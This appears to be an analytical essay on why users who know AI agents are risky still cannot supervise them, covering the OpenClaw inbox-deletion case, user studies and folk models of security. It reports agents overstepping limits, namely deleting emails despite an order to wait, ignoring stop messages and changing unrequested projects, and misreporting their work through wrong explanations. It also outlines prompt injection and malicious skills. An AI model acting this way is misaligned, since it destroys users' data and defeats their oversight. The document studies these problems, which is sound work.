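# Why users who know agents are risky still cannot supervise them

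## What supervising an agent involves

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending mail or editing files. Its mistakes can delete a folder or make a payment, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that the reader can ignore. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent. This means deciding what it may do, noticing when it goes wrong, stopping it, and checking and repairing the result. The user usually does this for a personal assistant.

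Users who know that agents are risky can still fail to supervise them, as a case from February 2026 shows. Summer Yue directs research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders through messaging apps, to her email. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she said she had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. Her screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what was going on, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents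 the keys to her emails*.

Yue blamed the size of the inbox. The same request had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but the real one was big enough to trigger compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of how much text a model can take in at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary. She wrote that her instruction got lost in that summary. The evidence is her own posts and screenshots, which Krebs on Security (2026) and other outlets retold. The diagnosis is also hers, but it is plausible. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, warns that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation.

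Her stop messages seem to have failed because they did not match OpenClaw's list of stop phrases. A phrase on the list works only if it is the whole message. The release notes for the version numbered for the day after her post record additions to the list, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact words "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). Nobody could have worked out from ordinary English which words would halt the program, because that depended on its code.

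Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the case that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The OpenClaw developers make the same distinction in their security documentation, where they describe guardrails written into the model's instructions as "soft guidance only" and attribute hard enforcement to settings that the program itself checks. One of OpenClaw's settings controls whether the program asks the user before it runs a command, with values ranging from never to always. As of May 2026, the default for a personal assistant was never to ask, which the developers call intentional. To a user, typing "confirm before acting" into a chat can look like the same precaution as a setting that forces a confirmation, but the program still enforces the setting after the model has lost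 the typed instruction.

Yue, a safety specialist, is unlikely to have underrated the dangers of AI, but she lacked two specific facts about this program: where her instruction was stored and what would stop a run from a phone. A reader quoted by Windows Central wondered whether she had been testing the guardrails on purpose, but she called it a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards produced an apology and a promise that it would not happen again, but the promise was only more text and did not by itself restrict the agent.

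### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that can act on its output. The program sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model responds with text, tool calls or both. A tool call is a request to a program or service, for example to read a file or make a payment. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

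Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix failing software tests. In the first round, the model requests a command that runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it requests the contents of two files. In the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and everything passes. The model then writes a closing message. A larger task can chain dozens of tool calls, and the loop itself doesn't require a person to look at any of them. The commands in Yue's screenshots follow the same pattern, with searches of the inbox, deletions, and a comment about continuing to loop until everything old was cleared.

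The model only requests an action and a separate program carries it out, so software can intervene between the two. An approval prompt is a message shown at this point, while the agent works, that asks the user to allow or deny the next action. A standing rule acts at the same point but sets in advance whether a whole class of actions is allowed, requires a prompt or is forbidden. Together with the accounts and files the agent can reach, these controls determine its authority, meaning what it is technically able and permitted to do in a given session. Denying a tool call blocks that action but does not end the task. The model receives the refusal as the result of the call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

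Agents also accumulate state. Everything in a session, including file contents and command output, stays in the text the model works from until compaction shortens it. OpenClaw saves session transcripts to disk. Developers using Anthropic's software can put lasting rules in a special file, which the program reinserts with every request so that compaction cannot remove them, but nothing forces the model's output to comply with those rules. Some effects remain after the task is over. OpenClaw's scheduling tool can create jobs that keep running after the original chat has ended. Closing the chat window does not stop those jobs, remove installed packages or restore altered settings.

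A skill is an add-on that gives an agent new instructions and sometimes new code and access. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes how the program loads skills into the model's prompt when it prepares a session. It can also refresh them partway through, so a change to a skill's file takes effect on the agent's next turn. The developers advise users to treat skill folders as trusted code and to restrict who can modify them. Installing a skill is therefore closer to installing software than to saving a text file, even if the skill reads like ordinary instructions.

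Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The agent loop makes this possible because it puts whatever a tool returns into the same stream of text as the user's words. Even an agent that only its owner can message is exposed if it reads text from strangers, as a mail agent does. Models have become much harder to fool. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent both did the harmful thing and concealed it from the user. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. But the same page also cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them, and it recommends enforced limits around anything the user could not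 bear to lose.

Yue's agent overreached, meaning it acted beyond the task it was given. She reported no attack on the agent, but a supervisor has to be ready for both attacks and overreach.

### Two kinds of knowledge

General risk awareness is the belief that agents can cause harm, without knowing how this agent could do so here. Operational understanding is knowledge of a particular agent's access, actions and effects that is good enough to decide when to allow, stop, check or undo. Two statements about the same agent show the difference:

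- "It's risky to let OpenClaw near my email, because it could delete something important."
- "OpenClaw can run any command on my Mac without a prompt, my request to ask first is only a line in the conversation, and I may have to be at the computer to stop it."

Both statements could have been true of Yue's agent that evening. A person who believes only the first might refuse to use the agent, or might use it and worry. But the first statement is equally true before a harmless search and before a mass deletion, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. A person who knows the second can take specific precautions, such as turning on the enforced prompt, staying near the machine, or trying a copy of the inbox first. The second statement includes nothing about neural networks, but a new skill or a changed setting can make any part of it false. Interviews with OpenClaw users, discussed in the next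 section, show how often people have the first kind of knowledge without the second.

### Four forms of oversight work

Professional software developers should have the best operational understanding of agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 of them, held in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work at least once a week, 12 of them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users and expect less experienced people to have a harder time. They interviewed no lay users to test this, but it seems very likely.

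The researchers sort what the developers did into four forms of supervision: limits set beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. They acknowledge that this sorting partly reflects the interview questions, which covered the time before, during and after a run. It is still useful because the four forms require different knowledge.

Everyone interviewed saw a need for limits set beforehand, which the paper calls "a priori control", but they put very different amounts of effort into setting them. One engineering manager kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete, another developer continually revised a file of base instructions, and a third used the default mode and had hardly touched the configuration. Several felt that they had little control whatever they did. One used an agent that another team had set up and did not know who had chosen the model. Others did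 not know what happened to the data they gave their agents, including customer data. The paper's category includes both deny lists and written instructions, but the inbox case is a reason to treat them separately, since a program can enforce a deny list while an instruction file depends on the model following it. To set limits well, a supervisor has to know what the agent can reach, what the defaults permit, and which limits the program enforces.

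Joint planning takes place before the agent starts the task. Developers drafted plans with the agent, argued with it about the design, wrote the crucial fragment of code themselves when the plan kept getting the main idea wrong, and split big jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned from experience not to go "completely hands-off", because the agent would make an important technical decision, lose track of it hours later and decide the other way, until the project was a mix of conflicting decisions. It is hard to judge how much to spell out. Developers had to explain that a Python project should be in Python, yet they left out requirements so obvious to them that they never thought to write them down. The supervisor therefore has to know the task well enough to see which decisions the request leaves open. For an inbox, those might be what counts as old and whose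 messages to keep regardless of age.

Most participants never deliberately read the agent's trace, the record of its steps that is shown to the user, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is because the tasks were small. On production software an agent typically ran for between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so people could wait for the result. The researchers list as a limitation that this habit may not carry over to longer runs. An agent's account of what it is doing can also differ from what it does. One developer estimated that about 10% of the explanations were wrong, and these were delivered as confidently as the rest. Participants relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as a run that took too long. Trying to correct an agent mid-run often failed, and one developer had given up on it, preferring to stop, rewrite the request and start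 again. A person watching live has to know what a normal run looks like, how far to believe the trace, and how to stop the agent. Yue knew the first two and spotted the problem within minutes, but did not know how to stop the agent.

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward. How strict they were depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know what it did, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was slow because the reviewer had not written the code. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent a good while finding her way around the code. Each time the agent fixed a fault, it might have changed something elsewhere, so developers had to check everything again.

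Developers coped by taking shortcuts, of which the researchers describe four:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and change summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they were out of their depth.

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, and they are probably right that users cannot review everything. But they did not measure how often each shortcut lets an error through, so we know from the interviews what experienced people do, but not whether it works. Checking the plan would not have caught the inbox deletions, because the agreed plan was to suggest and wait. Tests are a better substitute if someone has written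 good ones, as several participants pointed out.

The fourth shortcut raises concerns about lay users. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but said he was no judge of Go. Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Both were professionals working at the limits of their expertise, and they could still run the code. Someone without technical training lacks the expertise to judge an agent's commands, and has no test suite for checking changes to an inbox. To review the agent's work, that person has to know what it changed, what the right result would have looked like, and which changes can still be undone.

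## What users can and cannot say about their agents

In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) asked 16 people of mixed technical ability what an agent such as OpenClaw can access, what it might change and what stays behind after they remove it. Twelve recognized a general risk but could not say specifically what a skill can do. Many were also unsure what the agent could access and whether it would ask before acting.

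### The corpus and the interviews

Peng and Li began by collecting OpenClaw's official documentation, along with security advisories, research on malicious skills, news stories, tutorials and discussion posts about it. They relied on the documentation, the advisories and first-hand technical reports for facts about the software, and used news and tutorials mainly to learn how people come across it. From these sources they built a database of events, including campaigns of malicious skills, public installation events and the appearance of paid removal services.

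They then sorted the risks by when they arise: before installation, during installation, while the user connects the agent to files and accounts, while the agent works, and afterward. The order matters because users grant most of the authority early and often ask what they allowed only at the end. Someone who installs a skill and links a browser profile on the first day may not question either until something looks odd weeks later. The corpus was preparation for the interviews, so it does not show how common these problems are.

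The participants were 20 to 38 years old. Some had little technical background, some had used or configured AI tools, and some were experts who had deployed or inspected agents. Several had used OpenClaw or a similar agent, while others knew such agents only from tutorials, news, installation services or friends. The interviewers asked how each person first heard of agents, what they thought agents could do, how they decided whether to trust a skill, and what they believed an agent might have changed after a task.

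The questions used two concrete scenarios. In one, the participant installs a skill from a third party. In the other, an agent gets a Python project running on the participant's own computer, which may involve installing packages, changing configuration and leaving something behind. In both, one ordinary request may also bring new access or lasting changes. Participants also looked at rough mock-ups of screens showing what an agent had done.

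Peng and Li give counts for only three of their nine findings. For the rest, they write only of "many" or "several" participants. The gaps below are therefore better evidence of what people fail to understand than of how many people fail to understand it.

### What participants could not explain

The figure of 12 concerns skills. One participant could not tell whether a skill was "actually running code or just telling the agent what to do". Another did not know whether to imagine "an extension, a script, or just a smarter prompt", which seemed to differ greatly in danger. The confusion is reasonable, because a skill can be any of these. OpenClaw tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious instructions in OpenClaw's public collection of skills, warns that a compromised skill could steal card numbers and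 wallet credentials or run hidden malware.

People already had only a vague understanding of add-ons before agents became popular. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, found four mental models of how a chatbot, the company behind it and its plugins fit together. In only one did data flow directly from the chatbot to the plugins. A user with any of the other three would have less reason to ask what a plugin receives.

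Participants could usually name one or two things worth protecting from an agent, such as documents or API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access a service. They tended to overlook browser data, scheduled tasks and command-line settings. One participant had thought the agent dealt mostly with files and commands. When the interviewer brought up browser passwords, network ports and .bashrc, a file of commands that runs whenever a terminal window opens, this participant realized they did not know where the boundary was. An agent that edits .bashrc can affect everything the user later does in a terminal.

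An agent can also carry information from one person to another. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a lab whose students share one agent. One student asks it to remember that they will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment, and another later asks who is free on Friday. If the agent keeps both conversations in the same context, the private detail can affect its answer. Neither student would see this from their own chat. The example is hypothetical but based on OpenClaw's documentation, according to which direct messages may share a session unless someone sets up stronger isolation.

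Some participants assumed that an agent would ask before each meaningful action. One expected it to "kind of stop and ask me a lot" and said that it would feel very different if it kept going after the first instruction. That expectation is wrong under OpenClaw's default, which is never to ask, but right under other settings, where the requests sometimes annoy users. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 in which people described their own use of OpenClaw. One poster complained that a Mac Mini kept requesting permission for things the poster had asked for, and took this as a sign of a faulty setup. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and so had to keep a browser window open to authorize each step. Whether an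 agent asks first depends on its settings, so users have to know how their own agent is set and where its requests will appear.

Protective measures were just as unclear to users. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what a program inside it can reach, and Docker is a common tool for making one. One participant knew that people recommend both but said, "I could not explain exactly what that would protect me from". Docker can keep an agent away from the computer's other files, but it can't protect an email account if the agent holds the login. Yue's agent could have deleted the same messages from inside a sandbox, because the messages were on a mail server and the agent had permission to manage them. Some users do know what their precaution is for. One Reddit poster ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it could not reach the poster's own files.

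Participants with and without technical experience worried about removing the agent. One said they would not know after uninstalling it "whether it is really gone". Another wondered about leftover packages, changed settings and a forgotten file of credentials. Uninstalling OpenClaw can indeed leave things behind. OpenClaw divides removal into four parts: the background service, the saved state, the workspace and the app. To remove all four, a user has to select each one or use an option that covers them all. Removing only the saved state leaves the workspace folders in place. OpenClaw's *Uninstall* includes separate steps for when the command-line program is gone but the service is still running. A preview option shows what the uninstaller will remove. But a package the agent installed for a Python project, or a line it added to .bashrc, is not one of OpenClaw's own parts, so the user has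 to know about it to undo it.

Participants worried about such changes even while the agent was installed. One feared a series of small alterations more than a single big mistake, because they would have no way to tell later why the computer behaved differently. Several wanted an account of what had happened more than extra warnings, so Peng and Li designed AgentTrace, a prototype that displays an agent's actions and their lasting effects.

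The interview method probably makes some of these gaps look larger than they are in practice. Participants had to answer on the spot, and many revised their answers as soon as the interviewer named a port or a startup file. They might have looked these things up before a real installation. Those who had never run an agent also had little reason to know how to remove one. Peng and Li do not split the 12 by experience, so it is unclear how much of the confusion over skills comes from unfamiliarity, though they report that it occurred in all three groups.

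### Trust in friends, installers and popularity

Fourteen of the 16 participants took an interest in agents because of urgency, pressure or social influence, not after deliberately looking into security. One said they "did not start from asking whether it was safe" but from a feeling that they would be left behind. Another felt obliged to learn because everyone around them was talking about agents. A smaller number were curious, including one who wanted to see whether an agent could really do things on their computer.

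Participants without technical skills would often rely on others for installation, whether by asking a friend, following a tutorial, using a ready-made cloud setup or paying an installer. One would find help because "I would not know what those commands or settings really mean". Another would trust a knowledgeable friend's setup more than their own attempt to inspect it. A third, asked about protection, also said they would get someone technical to help.

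Having a competent friend install the agent is partly sensible, because the friend can turn on an enforced approval prompt or keep the agent off the computer that holds the family photographs. But whoever installs the agent also decides what it can access, and the person who later supervises it needs to know those decisions. In the Reddit posts that Ma and colleagues read, users described setting the agent's access when they installed it, not during a task. A user who hands over the installation may therefore never learn what the agent can access.

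Participants chose skills based on popularity, a well-made tutorial or an official appearance. Few would regularly read a skill's code, and even technical participants did so selectively. One participant would trust the source unless something already looked suspicious. These signals are weak. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* reports that Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party skill and found it sending data out. Reading a skill once is not enough either, because a single registry command updates every installed skill, and the new versions may contain different instructions.

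Some Reddit posters kept giving their agents more access. One was working on giving the agent a phone number and a funded debit card. Risk was seldom the main subject of a post. Ma and colleagues could identify an outcome in 44,767 posts, and they labeled that outcome as exposure to risk in only 1,026 of them, about 2%. The share of posts that mention risk is higher, since each post received just one outcome label. People who post about OpenClaw are also likely to be keener on it than those who tried it and gave up. Even so, the pattern fits Peng and Li's interviews, in which people worried about agents but did not base their decisions about whether or how to adopt them on that worry.

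### What software practitioners can see

Software practitioners know what a script is and can read the changes an agent makes to a file, so one would expect them to do much better. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 using answer options drawn from the interviews. Fourteen of the interviewees used AI assistants daily, and 12 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

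In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave, 24.3% said they partly did, and 0.9% said they did not. Yet 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. These answers are compatible because a person can know how agents work in general without knowing whether a particular agent did what it reported. One respondent understood the technical setup but still sometimes doubted an agent's account of its actions. The 73.0% figure measures confidence, since nobody tested the respondents' understanding, and Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overestimate how much they understand. Almost half of the interviewees, who could answer in their own words, described their understanding as partial or absent.

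Practitioners understand their agents mostly through work they can inspect. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% checked its reasoning, logs or steps, and 39.1% used another tool or agent as a check. One interviewee steps in when an agent claims to have done something but does not show the changes. Another said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

The 67.0% is surprising because most developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues a year earlier never deliberately read the trace. Agents may now run long enough for the trace to be worth reading, or survey respondents may say they check logs when they only glance at them occasionally. The second explanation has some support, because 42.1% of those who answered the later questions said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because they lack time, are tired or have too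 much of it to read.

Experienced interviewees did not know how a tool decides what to do or when to request permission, or what happens to the data they give it. One understood the basics of machine learning but not what his code editor was doing in the background. Another could not follow sub-agents, which the main agent starts to work on parts of a task at the same time. "Honestly, you can't really perceive that", this person said of the sub-agents' instructions and activity. A third found individual permission messages easy to understand but lost track of the agent after bypassing them.

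One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while it was debugging a program. Codex stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

Expertise helps users most in deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. Of the 107 respondents who answered the permission questions, 61.7% would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant root access, which means full administrative control of the machine. 98.1% were more willing to grant permission when the agent would only read. This preference makes sense as protection against damage, but an agent can expose a secret just by reading the file that contains it, so read-only access is safe only if the user also knows which files it covers.

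A user can correctly understand an agent's permissions even when they are broader than the task requires. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. The interviewee knew what the agent was permitted to do but did not predict that it would go beyond the request. Users also don't always try to work out what a permission request means, even when they could. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

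Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports, and their volunteers may have had unusually strong opinions about agents. Public incident reports describe particular failures, often with logs attached. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from the public issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Most of the people involved were experienced developers. In 17 incidents, the control that users relied on worked as built, but they could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it.

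A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. When the agent edited files through shell commands instead, it worked without the rules, and the user noticed only days later, after a corrupted file had reached the backups. General programming skill would not have revealed that difference. In five other incidents, people mistook a written instruction for an enforced limit, and in five they did not know about something the agent or tool could do. One of those last five people learned that their sign-in email address had ended up in ten saved versions of their code. A control that the person had understood correctly failed in only three incidents.

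Yan picked well-documented cases and was the only person to categorize them, so 17 in 30 is not an estimate of how often this happens. The cases do suggest that what experienced users don't know is often a fact about the product that it does not display.

### Imagined access

Users can also overestimate what an agent can access. In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who used agents that operate websites and other on-screen interfaces. Fourteen were men, and all had university degrees, 11 of them a master's or a doctorate. Many still had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared. Some believed that an agent could collect internal company files stored on their laptops or expose their payment details, and the researchers considered both beliefs mistaken. Others assumed, without evidence either way, that companies trained their models on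 user data or kept it on cloud servers.

Whether such a belief is mistaken depends on the product. An agent that works in a browser on a remote computer can't open files on the user's laptop, but OpenClaw can if it runs on that laptop. The participants used various agents, including some they had built themselves, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which agent each belief was about. The fear about payment details is harder to dismiss, because an agent that fills in a checkout page may well see them. PrivWeb, the same researchers' privacy tool, treats financial information on a web page as highly sensitive and hides it from the agent unless the user allows access.

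The interviews are more convincing as evidence that users could not find out what their agents could access. One participant said he would never read the documentation because he had neither the time nor the expertise to judge it. A user like him may guard files that the agent cannot open but overlook a password on the page it is reading.

### What happens when people use an agent

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people using an agent for the first time, whereas neither Peng and Li nor Salerno and colleagues watched anyone supervise one. The agents were Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which could both control a web browser. Each participant thought aloud while working on two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The three tasks were planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

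Fourteen of the 31 participants met at least one operational error, and many did not recognize the errors. Operator generally froze without an error message, so people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. "I didn't realize it was failing", one said. Operator also asked users to press a "Take Over" button, sign in to a website and then return control. One participant thought Operator was handing the whole job back. Manus, by contrast, showed a long, fast log of its steps. A participant who saw "scrolling down" and "clicking element" in the log could not tell whether these entries were normal or meant something had gone wrong.

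Participants nevertheless liked the agents, and the average usability scores they gave were mostly good or excellent. Satisfaction with the result is evidently a poor indicator of whether a user would notice a failure. The Reddit posts, written by people who chose to use an agent in their own lives, show a similar split. Ma and colleagues used a model to classify whether each post described something the writer cared about, such as autonomy or privacy, as supported or undermined. The model chose "supported" for 67.7% of the posts about how well the agent did the task, but for only 29.4% of those about the work of watching and checking the agent.

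Some of the problems Shome and colleagues saw may disappear with practice. A person who has watched Operator freeze may recognize it the next time, and OpenAI has since replaced Operator with a newer agent. The tasks were also easy and put none of the participants' own files at risk. None of these studies followed ordinary users for weeks while an agent worked on their own mail and documents, so it is unclear how many of these problems would go away with experience.

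## How folk models turn worry into the wrong precautions

People who don't know what their agent can reach still have to decide whether to install it, which accounts to connect and when to check on it. They base these decisions on the folk models they already have, which are simplified everyday accounts of how a threat or system works. Most research on folk models of security concerns viruses and hackers on home computers, but it helps explain how someone can worry, take precautions and still do nothing about the actual danger.

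### From a picture of the threat to a decision

A folk model of a threat includes beliefs about who the targets are and how the harm arrives, and people use these beliefs to work out what would protect them. An ordinary person who thinks hackers only go after the rich sees no need to do anything. Someone who thinks viruses arrive as email attachments is careful with attachments but sees little point in installing updates. People then ignore expert advice that they think wouldn't help against the threat they have in mind. They may also ignore advice because following it takes too much effort, even if their beliefs about the threat are correct.

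*Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) draws on interviews with 33 home computer users who had no training in computer security. Wash chose them to be as varied as possible, so the interviews show the range of models but not how common each one is. He found four models of viruses and other malicious software, and four of hackers. One person can hold several at once. The table gives the main beliefs in each model and the precautions that follow from them.

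| Model | What the person expects | What seems worth doing | What seems pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | Trouble of some unclear kind | General caution | Any precaution that takes real effort |
| Viruses are buggy software | The computer runs badly after the user installs a faulty program | Care over what to download and run | Scanning for infections that arrive by themselves |
| Viruses cause mischief | Annoying, visible problems | Avoiding shady websites, keeping backups | Scanning a computer that seems fine |
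| Viruses support crime | Silent theft of personal information | Antivirus software and regular scans | Backups, since a thief only copies the data |
| Hackers are graffiti artists | Young show-offs who vandalize computers | Backups, being ready to reinstall everything | Looking for an intruder who leaves no sign |
| Hackers are burglars | Criminals who look for financial details wherever they can get in | Strong passwords, a firewall | Backups |
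| Hackers are criminals after big fish | Attacks on rich or important people | Nothing, for an ordinary person | Almost everything |
| Hackers are contractors for organized crime | Theft of large databases | Care over which companies hold one's data | Protecting the home computer |

Many people believe that hackers are mischievous teenagers looking for attention, Wash said in Michigan Public's *Myths about online threats impact computer security* (2011). Suppose someone who holds this graffiti model is told that a security update is ready and the computer needs to restart. They expect a hacker to leave a sign, such as a defaced screen or missing files. They see none, so they conclude that nobody has broken in. They postpone the restart because it would interrupt their work to prevent something that doesn't seem to be happening. They do back up their photographs, because vandals delete things.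 Both decisions are sensible given the belief, but the update might have closed the hole that a quieter attacker would use, and the backup does nothing to keep that attacker out.

A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over and uses to attack other people, for instance by sending spam or flooding a website with traffic. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in the folk models. None of the eight models includes the idea that an attacker might want the computer itself, to use against somebody else. Someone who expects mischief or vandalism looks for visible damage, but a computer in a botnet can seem to work normally. Someone who expects burglars may reason that there is nothing on the computer worth taking. People who believe attackers go after big fish or large databases do not think they are targets. The crime model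 comes closest to prompting the right precautions, because regular scans for silent infections may also catch botnet software. But in that model the criminal wants the owner's information, so an owner who keeps nothing valuable on the computer has little reason to scan it.

Years later, still only 16% of online adults in the United States knew the term "botnet" (Pew Research Center, 2017). The question tested vocabulary, so some of the others may have understood the idea without knowing the name.

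### How far the models explain behaviour

In *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), Wash and his colleague Emilee Rader surveyed 1,993 US internet users about some of these beliefs. They asked about three beliefs concerning viruses, such as whether viruses create visible problems, and two about whom hackers target. They also asked what people regularly did to protect their computers. Many participants held their beliefs only weakly, and these people were the least likely to say they took precautions. Wash and Rader conclude that educating users takes more than giving them information, and that different people need different messages.

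The people with weak beliefs resemble those in the interviews who knew only that viruses are bad. Users who know only that agents are risky are in a similar position. But the survey can't show that weak beliefs cause inaction. People who take little interest in computers might both have vague beliefs and take few precautions. The survey also relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour.

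Thompson and McGill (2017), in *Mining the Mind*, turned Wash's models into a questionnaire and collected usable answers from 609 US adults. Their results suggest that the "not me" models are fairly rare. Asked whom hackers usually target, 54% ranked "anyone" first, 35% ranked targets of opportunity first, and only about 11% chose one of the two answers that excluded people like themselves. Most respondents also thought that people use viruses and hacking to get information. Only 17% said the main purpose of viruses was to disrupt government or business systems, the answer closest to what a botnet often does. So most respondents believed they could be targets, but few thought of attacks that would use their computer against someone else.

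Thompson and McGill's results suggest that Wash's eight models are better read as a catalogue of beliefs that people combine in various ways than as eight types of user. Using software to group similar answers, the researchers found two clusters of people for viruses, one centred on crime (76%) and one on mischief (24%). They also found two for hackers, nearly equal in size, which differed mainly in whether people thought hackers worked alone or for organized crime. The questionnaire offered few beliefs beyond those Wash had already described, so it could hardly have revealed new models.

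The link between folk models and behaviour was weak. About half the sample answered questions about five recommended precautions on mobile devices. Those who pictured organized crime reported taking an average of 2.41, compared with 2.01 for those who pictured independent hackers. The two virus clusters did not differ significantly. But counting precautions is a poor test of Wash's idea, because a folk model should affect which precautions people take more than how many. Someone who only made backups would get the same count as someone who only ran scans.

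The stronger evidence for the mechanism therefore comes from interviews in which people explained their decisions, though some of them may have skipped a precaution out of habit and found a reason afterward. Thompson and McGill also cite Blythe and Camp (2012), in which a simulated user programmed with a folk model made decisions similar to a human's. This shows that a folk model could be enough to produce such decisions, but not that it usually does.

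Technical knowledge seems to help less than one might expect. For *My Data Just Goes Everywhere*, Kang, Dabbish and colleagues (2015) asked 28 people with and without technical backgrounds to draw and explain how the internet works. The technical participants drew more detailed diagrams, with more of the organizations that data passes through, and people with more detailed models saw more places where someone could intercept their data. Yet the researchers found no direct relationship between technical background and what people did to protect themselves. A sample of 28 is too small to rule out a modest relationship, but the result fits the idea that people can know how a system works without knowing what to do about a threat.

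Studies of encryption and web security show that people also misunderstand the protection, not just the attacker. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) summarizes research in which most users thought that encrypting their communications was futile. Anyone who expects encryption to fail has no reason to choose an encrypted messaging app, however worried they are about eavesdroppers. The paper also cites a study of ordinary users and system administrators that found a wide range of misconceptions about HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic.

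People can expect too much from private browsing. It stops the browser from saving a record of the sites someone visits, but the company that provides the internet connection can still see them. Only 39% of internet users knew this, according to Pew Research Center. Someone worried about that company seeing their browsing may therefore turn on private browsing and wrongly feel protected.

People may choose the wrong precautions partly because of where they learn about security. In *Identifying Patterns in Informal Sources of Security Information*, Rader and Wash compared news articles, expert advice pages, and stories about friends and family. The stories were mostly about who carries out attacks, the advice was about how attacks work, and the news was about the consequences. Rader and Wash suggest this may keep people from connecting a protective measure with the threat they care about.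 Someone who reads about an agent that deleted an inbox learns what can happen, but not necessarily which setting would have prevented it.

### When a wrong model is good enough

In *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, Wash and Rader (2011) argue that users don't need correct models, because a technically wrong model sometimes leads to good security decisions. Turning every user into an expert was also unrealistic, since more than 80 million US households had a computer and an internet connection, and people with little security knowledge looked after the vast majority of those computers. Wash and Rader propose that researchers look for ways to shape people's models toward good decisions, whether or not the models become accurate.

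Someone who thinks of hackers as burglars might turn the computer off at night, just as they lock the front door. Most attacks on home computers are automated rather than aimed at a chosen house. But a computer that is off is still out of reach, so a more accurate idea of hackers would not improve the decision to turn it off.

Two examples from Thompson and McGill, neither about computers, show when a folk model fails. People who think electricity flows like water in a garden hose may try to light a bulb by running a single wire to it from a battery, but the bulb stays dark because it needs a complete circuit. The hose model fails people who have to build the circuit, but it does no harm to those who only flip a light switch, because whoever wired the house has already dealt with everything the model leaves out.

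The other example is the 1994 disaster at the Moura coal mine in Queensland, Australia, where a gas explosion killed 11 miners. Overheating coal caused the explosion, and there had been evidence of the heating for six weeks. A later analysis blamed a folk model that coal takes six months to reach a dangerous temperature. Despite their experience, experts at the mine dismissed or played down the warnings because they did not fit this model. A rule like that can seem reliable for years if nothing contradicts it.

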